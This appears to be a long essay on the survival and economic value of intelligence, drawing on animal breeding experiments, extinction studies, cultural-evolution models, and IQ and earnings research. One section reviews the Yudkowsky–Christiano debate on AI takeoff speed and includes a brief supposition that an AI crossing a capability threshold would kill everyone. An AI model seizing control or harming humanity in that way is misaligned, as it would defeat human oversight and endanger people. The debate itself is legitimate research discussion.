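If *s* and *c* are both 0.1, the learner's success is 0.8. It does better than the fixed habit when red is right in 70 percent of generations (*p* = 0.7). It does worse when red is right in 90 percent (*p* = 0.9), because it loses a fifth of its potential success to learning what an animal with the fixed habit nearly always gets right from birth.

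The returns to intelligence are also limited in this model. A better learner needs less trial and error, but *s* can't fall below zero, so even a bird that always knew the right berry at first sight would gain only another 0.1. If the brain it needed to do this raised *c* by more than 0.1, the bird would be worse off than the ordinary learner.

The model leaves out the risk of extinction. If the wrong habit starves every bird in the same year, the lineage ends, however well it did on average, so a learner's steady results are worth more than the model implies. The model also assumes that lessons stay true for life, but if the nourishing berry changed every morning, yesterday's lesson would be useless. Finally, it assumes that the fixed habit is a good one to begin with. Mery found that flies can evolve better learning even in a constant environment, perhaps because learning helps while the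 inborn habit is still wrong.

### Breeding for larger brains

Comparisons between species can't easily show what a larger brain does, because species differ in so many other ways. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by breeding guppies for brain size. They could only weigh the brains of dead fish, so they let each pair breed first. In each of three separate stocks of 75 pairs, they kept the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length and the 15 with the smallest. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by 9 percent.

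The researchers then trained females to expect food on the side of the tank marked with a certain number of symbols, either two or four. The large-brained females learned this better. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced 19 percent fewer offspring. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) later found, in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, that the large-brained fish didn't make up for their smaller guts by eating more eagerly or digesting more efficiently.

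The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that the large-brained females had learned better. They suggested that the small-brained ones might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or that the large-brained ones might have preferred one number of symbols all along. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues gave good answers to both objections in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). They replied that the training food was the only food the fish got, and that all of them ate every day. Untrained large-brained and small-brained fish from the same stocks also did not differ in their preferences.

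It is less clear how far the advantage extends. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when it led to a female (*A larger brain confers a benefit*). But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size made no difference to how they learned. By the fifth generation, the two groups already differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons.

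In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half with large brains and half with small ones. After a few weeks they added a pike cichlid, which naturally preys on guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, about 50 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44 percent of the small-brained ones. Among males, 38 percent of the large-brained and 40 percent of the small-brained fish survived, a difference that chance could easily explain. Large-brained males are more colourful, which attracts females but probably also predators.

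At the end of the experiment, there were about 15 percent more survivors among the large-brained females than among the small-brained ones. But if each large-brained female had 19 percent fewer young, the group's next broods would together be about 7 percent smaller (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93). After another thirteen weeks at the same death rates, the large-brained group would be about 7 percent ahead. This calculation is rough because the 19 percent comes from fish in laboratory tanks and earlier broods count too. Still, it suggests that a brain that reduces reproduction overall in safe water can increase it in dangerous water.

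### Breeding for better learning

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies directly for learning ability. They gave the flies a choice of two foods to lay their eggs on, one containing bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both foods without quinine, and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which food to avoid therefore left more offspring. Over the experiment's 51 generations, the flies became better at learning.

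They also became worse at other things. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of the better learners competed less well. The flies have this disadvantage whether or not they ever use their ability. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004) compared flies that repeatedly had to learn with flies of the same stock that didn't, and Mery's thesis reports that using the ability puts flies at a disadvantage too. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues found that flies bred for learning died sooner, and that young flies from stocks bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well than others.

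Better learning seems to do wasps little harm. *What are the costs of learning?* found no loss in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs in parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. The only sign of a drawback was that the wasps gradually lost their advantage once selection stopped. But they lived in comfortable conditions, which may have hidden some of the harm, since the flies' larvae showed their weakness when they had to compete.

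All these animals improved within a modest number of generations, so the wild populations already carried genes for larger brains or better learning. Natural selection had not made those genes universal, most likely because the benefits of a little more ability didn't outweigh the drawbacks where the animals lived.

### Larger brains in the wild

Some lineages did evolve large brains, and their members tend to live longer. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) gathered death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. Bigger birds have bigger brains, so the study compared each species' brain with the size expected for its body weight. For example, a cockatoo and a spruce grouse weigh about the same, but the grouse's brain is a third to a quarter the size (Harvard Gazette, *Big brains better for birds*, 2007). In species with larger brains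 for their body size, a smaller share of adults died each year. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* found that such species also tend to have longer lifespans.

The cause could also run the other way. A brain that takes years to grow and fill with experience is more useful to an animal that is likely to live long anyway, so a safe way of life might favour large brains. Birds that people have released outside their native range offer a better test, because a safe home can't explain success somewhere new to the species. *The size of birds' brains is key for their survival* (Sol, 2007) cites earlier work by Sol, Richard Duncan and others, who used records of more than 600 releases. They found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Kotrschal and colleagues' predator study mentions similar results for mammals and reptiles,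 but not for fish.

Young primates benefit too. *Slowly but Surely* found that large-brained species lose fewer young before breeding age, even though their young take longer to reach it. Large bodies also protected the young, but the effect of brain size was about twice as strong.

### Brain size and extinction

A trait can help individual animals survive and still endanger their species if it slows breeding so much that the population can't recover from losses. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction. They also tended to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

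Evidence from mammals that have already died out suggests the opposite. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed quickly and human hunters spread around the world. The living species had brains 83 percent larger, on average, than extinct species of the same body size.

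Much of that gap comes from a few groups of related animals. Among the sloths and anteaters, which have small brains, the largest extinct species in the data weighed 4.6 tonnes and the largest living one weighs 24 kilograms. Among elephants and their relatives, which have large brains, the figures are 11 tonnes and 3.9 tonnes. When Dembitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between such groups, the gap in brain size shrank to 53 percent, and when they used the full family tree, it fell to 14 percent. The last figure is the most reliable, because closely related species aren't independent pieces of evidence. Many of the small-brained species also lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. Even so, brain size improved predictions of which species survived, though body size mattered more.

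The two findings are compatible. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied extinction risk in living species, while Dembitzer and colleagues studied which species had survived an earlier wave of extinctions. A larger brain can make each animal harder to kill but also make the population slower to replace those that die, and which effect matters more depends on the threat. An elephant may learn to avoid people with spears, but that won't help it much against rifles or habitat loss.

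### Klotz's argument against general intelligence

Klotz goes further and questions whether general intelligence has any proven long-term survival value. He accepts that it has made humans dominant for now, but gives three reasons for doubt.

The oldest lineages have survived without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for about 450 million, and cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, for at least 2.7 billion. Mass extinctions don't seem to favour intelligence either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and about three quarters of all species died out, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Finally, Klotz thinks that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species that has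 it. Humans went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years, and engineered pandemics may be next. He concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open question, and that even an AI whose goals match ours could bring the same dangers.

It is unfair to compare the age of one species, *Homo sapiens*, with the ages of horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria, which are lineages of many species. Mammals as a group have lasted for over 200 million years, while a single mammal species typically lasts about a million. Humans are young even by that standard, but their record is short because they appeared recently.

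Klotz also picks lineages that we already know survived. Nearly every extinct species lacked general intelligence too, so one could use the same method to argue that lacking it is fatal. To know whether general intelligence helps, we would have to compare the survival rates of many lineages with and without it, but only one lineage has it. Klotz acknowledges this survivorship bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have at least shown that they can last, whereas no intelligent one has yet had the chance. That supports his claim that the question is open, but it isn't evidence that intelligence shortens a species' life.

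We can learn even less from the mass extinctions, because no animal alive at the time had general intelligence. Klotz thinks it significant that palaeontologists don't list brain size among the traits that helped species survive the asteroid, but they may have left it out because nobody tested it. Dembitzer and colleagues tested it for a later, much smaller wave of extinctions and found that it made a difference.

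Klotz's argument about self-made threats is his strongest, because the danger of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on how long horseshoe crabs have survived. It's less clear that only intelligent species create such threats. Cyanobacteria released oxygen that was poisonous to much of the life of their time, and some geologists think it set off a global freeze that could have killed most of the cyanobacteria too. It is also hard to derive a law from one species. Humans lived for nearly 300,000 years without the means to destroy themselves, and acquired them through accumulated knowledge rather than larger brains. The same knowledge might one day let them deflect an asteroid, which no other species could do. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view, and answers that so far the dangers have grown faster than the ability to prevent them.

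The main difficulty for the argument about AI is that Klotz measures success by persistence, while the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is about control. He chooses persistence because it doesn't favour clever species, and it is a reasonable measure of how well a lineage copes with the world. Horseshoe crabs have persisted since long before the first primate, yet people now catch them for bait and drain their blood for medical tests. Even if Klotz is right and our intelligence destroys us within a few thousand years, we will have controlled the chimpanzees' forests until then.

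## How humans came to outdo other apes

For most of our species' history, people had brains about as large as ours but little influence over what happened to other apes. Farms, sawmills and rifles came much later, though brains had not grown any larger, so individual intelligence can't fully explain human dominance.

According to the *cognitive niche* hypothesis, humans succeed because each of them can reason about causes, plan and invent. According to the rival *cultural niche* hypothesis, they succeed because they copy one another and keep whatever works better, which produces cumulative culture, including bows and kayaks that few of their users fully understand. If humans succeeded mainly by reasoning, a machine that reasons better than we do might outdo us quickly. If they succeeded mainly by accumulating culture, we also need to know how much of that culture the machine has and how fast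 it can add to it.

### Explorers without local knowledge

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich support the cultural explanation with cases of explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later made the flour themselves, ate a great deal of it and grew steadily weaker. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably skipped the steps that make it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

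Sir John Franklin's expedition did even worse. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846, and none of his 129 men came home, although Netsilik Inuit families lived in the area. From 1903 Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress in skins and drive dogs, and then sailed on.

These cases aren't controlled experiments. Amundsen had only six companions to feed, and Franklin's men may have been too many for the land to support, however much they knew. But there were only three explorers at Cooper Creek, and they had every reason to think hard about their food. The cases show that a few months of reasoning couldn't replace the knowledge local people had built up over many generations, but not how much reasoning went into building it up.

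### A wheel that improved without understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a device can improve even if its makers don't understand it. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Only two things affect its speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a lopsided wheel can get a better start if its centre of mass begins high enough.

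The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting times. On the first students' final tries, the wheels averaged about 124 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds per descent. By the fifth student, the average was 146, close to the maximum of about 154. The students then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first students scored 4.6 on average, and the fifth scored 4.5.

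In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor, but these chains did no better. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, perhaps because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, praised the experiment but told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, that the students had some understanding of the device, though an imperfect one. They didn't move the weights at random, and they tended to avoid settings that were bad in every respect. Their intuitions narrowed the search, and copying preserved the results. The experiment shows that people can improve a device without understanding it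 better, but because no student worked alone for all 25 tries, it doesn't show that the improvement requires a chain of people.

### Why the number of learners may matter

If people improve their tools mainly by copying the best ones, a larger group should do better, because its best member is likely to be more skilled. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose that *N* people each try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. Henrich calls the shortfall of the typical copy α and the spread of the results β. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

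Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss in copying. The part β ln *N* is how far the best of *N* people is likely to be above the average. It grows with *N* for the same reason that the fastest runner in a city is usually faster than the fastest in a village. The constant 0.577 comes from the distribution Henrich assumed, in which a few very good results pull the average slightly above the typical copy.

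Skill rises only if *N* exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). For a craft with α/β = 7, skill declines in any group of 615 or fewer learners. An easier craft with α/β = 5 needs only 84 learners, and a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. The same fall in population can make a harder craft decline while an easier one keeps improving. A larger β helps because, if learners make very different mistakes, some will be improvements that the next generation can copy.

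### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians' ancestors seem to have had more. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared shortly before, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians found the idea of eating fish disgusting. The Tasmanians' stone tools had improved somewhat, though.

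Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He counted only adults of one sex, since men and women had different crafts, and left out older people, which gave him about 800 learners. By his formula, that many learners can maintain any craft with α/β below about 7.3 but will gradually lose harder ones. He assumed that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as everyone else, so if he is right, a people can lose valuable technology without any change in their brains.

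Some archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Henrich answers that the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing, so climate is less likely to explain the Tasmanians' simple toolkit. Unlike the Tasmanians, the Yahgan and Ona stayed in contact with larger groups to the north, and they were at least twice as numerous. Others doubt that the Tasmanians ever fished, because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since it would be equally puzzling if they had never started.

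A more serious objection is that Tasmanian technology may not have become simpler overall. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that found that the lost bone tools were simple, and that Tasmanians went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding societies, those with larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But a later summary by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that more than two-thirds of all tests did not support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density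 does.

The model's assumptions are also open to question. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that it assumes a lot about how skill is distributed and how selectively people copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite effect in an experiment with paper planes, which flew further over the generations when each learner saw one earlier plane, but not when each saw two or four. The extra planes may have been too much to remember. The chains of learners that improved did about as well as people who practised alone.

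Population size therefore seems a doubtful explanation for Tasmania, and the experiments do not settle how much a chain of learners adds to individual practice. The weaker claim, that people depend on skills they could not reinvent in a lifetime, has better support. The deaths of Burke and Wills fit this claim whether or not Henrich's formula is correct.

### What apes don't pick up

Apes raised among humans have learned only a small part of human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. Gua learned to eat with a spoon but never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate her food calls. The bonobo Kanzi later did better, learning to communicate with a keyboard of symbols, but neither he nor any other ape went on to learn what an ordinary schoolchild learns.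 The ability to acquire culture must therefore depend on the brain as well as on exposure to it.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tried to find out what this ability consists of by giving the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causality, with tasks such as finding a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work. The social tests covered learning by watching, communication, and understanding what others see and intend. On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right and the orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes only 33 to 36 percent.

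Toddlers seem to outdo chimpanzees only in learning from others, not in reasoning about objects. A likely reason, according to *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, is that apes who watch someone use a tool seem to attend mainly to the result, while children also copy the actions.

This reading has problems. The tester was human, which may have helped the children in the social tests. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared apes that were nearly or fully grown with children who had most of their mental development ahead. The physical tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that baboons and macaques, which have much smaller brains, came close to apes on much of the same battery, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social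 cognitive skills* found the same for ravens. If a test hardly distinguishes a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence of how well either can reason.

Learning from others and reasoning alone may not be separate abilities. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. In zoos, where both lived under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems by themselves. One explanation is that natural selection for social learning also improves the mental abilities that individuals use on their own.

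So neither brains nor culture achieves much alone. Explorers died without the local culture, and apes surrounded by human culture couldn't use it. We therefore can't assign each a percentage of the credit, but we can explain particular differences. A modern city differs from a camp of 50,000 years ago almost entirely because of culture, while the difference between Gua and Donald must lie largely in their brains.

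Small improvements in learning can also have large effects. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each copy has a 90 percent chance of success, a chain of learners passes the skill on about ten times before someone fails, compared with about twenty times at 95 percent. Henrich's formula is even more sensitive to how well learners copy. If apes copied a craft so badly that α/β was 12 instead of 7, they would need about 91,000 learners to maintain it instead of 616. A moderate difference between brains could therefore determine whether a species accumulates skills over generations.

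### Two readings of the human case

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether a similar threshold lies ahead for AI. Their written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) was about Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds". *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that a modest change to a brain can have enormous effects. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some small set of changes must have made our ancestors' minds far more general. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals could later design nuclear reactors. If unguided evolution produced such a change, AI developers could come across one too.

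Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology or culture. An individual ape gains very little by passing its knowledge on, even if its descendants would gain a great deal over a thousand generations. A simple change that made apes much better at accumulating culture could therefore go unused for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. They should find such changes while the systems are still weak, so usefulness should grow fairly smoothly.

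A related argument is that the human leap was a one-time gain. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that in other species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on part of what they learned, each generation could build on the last one's discoveries. On this view, AI development has no similar gain ahead, and a language model already starts with much of what people have written down. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had at first found the human precedent fairly compelling, but became less convinced once he saw how much of the human leap came from a sharp cultural shift that AI training won't repeat.

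The cultural explanation doesn't refute Yudkowsky. It still involves a threshold, below which skills fade and above which they accumulate, and our ancestors apparently crossed it through changes to their brains. Christiano's reply also requires developers to notice the changes that matter. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique. It gives rough guesses of a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement. If Christiano's argument needs both to be true, these guesses give it at most a 30 percent chance of being right.

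### What would tell them apart

Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 to 4 percent he gives as normal. He also expected coding assistants, each a little less bad than the last, to make programming considerably faster well before AI could transform the world. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to limit what AI systems can change, keeping economic growth close to its trend until one crosses the threshold and kills everyone.

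Coding assistants have improved through many releases since 2021. But Yudkowsky had said that he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so his view didn't rule this out. Suppose steady improvement was 80 percent likely on Christiano's view and 40 percent likely on Yudkowsky's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Christiano's a probability of about 67 percent. The evidence favors Christiano, but it can't settle the matter, because progress below a threshold may look smooth on either view.

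The effects of particular changes to AI systems would be better evidence. If a small design change suddenly improved performance on many unrelated tasks that nobody had trained the system for, that would support Yudkowsky's view. If large gains kept requiring a lot of money and work, and the economy grew rapidly before any system could take control, that would support Christiano's.

The claim about inherited culture needs a separate test, on tasks where human writing offers little help. If that writing sets the limit, machines should be strong where people have recorded a lot and level off near the best human work. In Go, programs that learned only by playing against themselves surpassed human players, who could draw on a tradition thousands of years old. But a program can play millions of games of Go in a short time, and nobody can test millions of kayaks that fast. Stronger evidence would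 be AI systems that keep making discoveries in fields where testing is slower and pass them on to their successors. Machines would then have begun to accumulate a culture of their own, and the gain from culture would not have been a one-time event.

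## What test-measured intelligence gets people

People who grow up in the same country inherit much of the same culture, so comparing them shows more directly how much a person's own mental abilities help them. Psychologists and economists have compared millions of people's test scores with their later job performance, income and wealth. They usually report the results as correlations, which are easy to misread.

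### What a correlation of 0.3 means

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that follows a large group of Americans born around 1960. Among 7,403 of them, intelligence scores correlated with later income at 0.30, according to *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on the study.

Test scores and outcomes can both be measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people differ. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points. If a test and an outcome correlate at *r*, we should expect someone who scores *z* standard deviations above average on the test to be *r* × *z* standard deviations above average on the outcome. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so if *r* is 0.3, we should expect their outcome to be 0.6 standard deviations above average. That person scored higher than 98 percent of people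 on the test, but their expected outcome is better than that of only about 73 percent.

The test accounts for *r*², or 9 percent, of the variance in the outcome. The other 91 percent remains among people with identical scores, so their outcomes vary almost as widely as everyone else's. The test matters more at the extremes. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 3.5 percent of people with an IQ of 130 reach the top 1 percent on the outcome, nearly five times the 0.7 percent for people with an IQ of 100.

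### Job performance

The best-known estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance is 0.51, from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The correlation in the raw data was only about 0.28. The higher figure adjusts for two problems that hide part of the connection. Supervisors' ratings are a noisy measure of how well someone works. Employers also tend to hire people who score well, so the workers in a study differ less in intelligence than the applicants did, a problem called *range restriction*. Similarly, height is a huge advantage in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who is best among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall.

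The corrections make a large difference. Suppose that two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.6. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.6 raises it to 0.36. Suppose also that scores are spread 1.5 times as widely among applicants as among workers. The standard correction for range restriction is

r′ = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

where *u* is the ratio of 1.5. It raises 0.36 to 0.50, almost exactly the famous figure.

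Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, objected to the second correction. In many of the studies, employers had tested existing workers whom they had hired by other means. These workers' scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores, but earlier reviews had often corrected the scores as if employers had used the test to choose the workers. With more cautious corrections, the estimate fell to 0.31. On the new figures, the best predictor may be a structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from SIOP, the American society of workplace psychologists.

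*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the larger corrections and the higher estimate. Some correction seems justified, because an employer who hires by school grades has selected partly for intelligence without giving a test. But studies from this century suggest a correlation of only about 0.22, so the lower estimate looks safer. Intelligence accounts for about 26 percent of the variance in job performance under Schmidt and Hunter's estimate, and about 10 percent under the re-estimate.

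Schmidt and Hunter's correlations between intelligence test scores and job performance also varied by type of job, from 0.23 for unskilled work to 0.58 for professional and managerial work. Even if all of these are too high, intelligence probably still helps more in more complex work.

### Education, income and wealth

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that tested people and then recorded their success years later. Scores correlated at about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. Schools reward much the same skills that the tests measure, while income also depends on what people choose to do, where they live and what employers need.

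Strenze called intelligence a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than school grades or the parents' social position. These predictors overlap, because parents with good jobs tend to have children who do well on tests. Schooling also raises test scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of school adds one to five IQ points. We therefore can't tell from a correlation between scores and success how much of the success intelligence caused.

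Zagorsky tried to separate these influences by comparing people who were alike in other respects. Each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income per year, so a 15-point difference corresponded to roughly $3,500 to $9,200. He found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. People with below-average scores were about as wealthy as others in similar circumstances, and some extremely intelligent people had got into financial difficulty, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007).

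If intelligence helps people get a good education and a good job, comparing only people "in similar circumstances", with the same education and job, hides that benefit. Zagorsky's result still suggests that higher scores don't do much to help people keep the money they earn.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

Some people suggest that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120. Ordinary school tests can't show whether this is true, because the best pupils get nearly everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, avoided this problem by giving gifted 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for 17-year-olds. Their scores on this much harder test varied widely.

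Even within the top 1 percent, those with the highest scores achieved more. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who later ran the study, reported in 2006 that about a quarter of participants in the top 1 percent and about half of those in the top 0.01 percent had earned doctorates, compared with roughly 1 percent of Americans. The higher scorers also published more scientific work and obtained more patents. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023) cites a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a spatial reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

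The American children aren't a random sample of gifted children. Their families chose to enter them for the test, and many took special courses afterwards. But these facts can't easily explain why the children differed so much from each other. More ability apparently keeps helping people in science and invention, even at levels few people reach, though this may not be true of running a company or a country.

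### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden is a good place to study people in top jobs, because for decades its army tested nearly every 18-year-old man. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the test results of 1.3 million men, including 26,000 who became chief executives, with later records. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five large-company chief executives were in the top 5 percent.

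Army psychologists had also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. This rating predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. When Adams and colleagues combined both measures with height, the median head of a large company ranked in the top 5 percent. But for every head of a large company, more than 100 managers had a better combination than that median and never ran a large company during the seven years of the study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of these executives' extra pay.

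Swedish politicians score above average on intelligence tests. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that average ability rises at each step from unsuccessful local candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament scored about as far above the population average as people in other elite occupations.

Family background doesn't explain this, because the politicians also did better than their brothers, and their parents' incomes and occupations were close to those of the whole population. But Swedish parties decide the order of the names on their ballots and seem to promote able candidates, so the result may depend on the parties as much as on the politicians. It could be very different in a country where leaders inherit or seize office.

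### The highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish test results for 59,000 men to examine whether the best-paid are also the most intelligent. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

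One explanation is that early luck leads to further success. A young lawyer who happens to land an important case gets better cases afterwards. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which, because of this process, the most successful people are less able on average than slightly less successful people.

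Even a real plateau wouldn't show that more intelligence is useless at the top. Suppose a country has 10 brilliant people, half of whom reach the highest level of pay, and 1,000 merely clever people, 5 percent of whom do. Of the 55 top earners, 50 are clever rather than brilliant, although a brilliant person was ten times as likely to reach that level. To find the returns to intelligence, we have to look at how much people earn at each score, rather than how people score at each level of pay.

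Terviö examined the relationship between test scores and earnings in both directions in Finnish data and found no plateau in either. Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, the average score rose by only 8 percentiles. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that his later work with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, which used data on more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway, found the steepest rise at the top in both countries.

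Nobody has explained why Sweden looks different. The top 1 percent in the Swedish study is only about 590 men, but that is enough to measure their average fairly well. Terviö suggests that the two countries may distinguish wages from investment income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he finds neither explanation fully convincing. Adams and colleagues found that the pay of Swedish chief executives rose steadily with their traits, though only weakly, which adds to the puzzle.

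The studies disagree about how test scores change with income at the very top, but they agree fairly well that top earners score about one standard deviation above average. A moderate correlation between income and test scores predicts roughly this gap. On a bell curve, the top 1 percent of earners are on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in income, so a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 would put their average test score 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

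### Do national averages matter more?

The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a country's average IQ score matters far more to its people than their own scores do. By his estimates, each IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages within a country, but about 6 percent higher output per person across countries. A 15-point difference would therefore go with 16 percent higher wages within a country and 140 percent higher output per person across countries.

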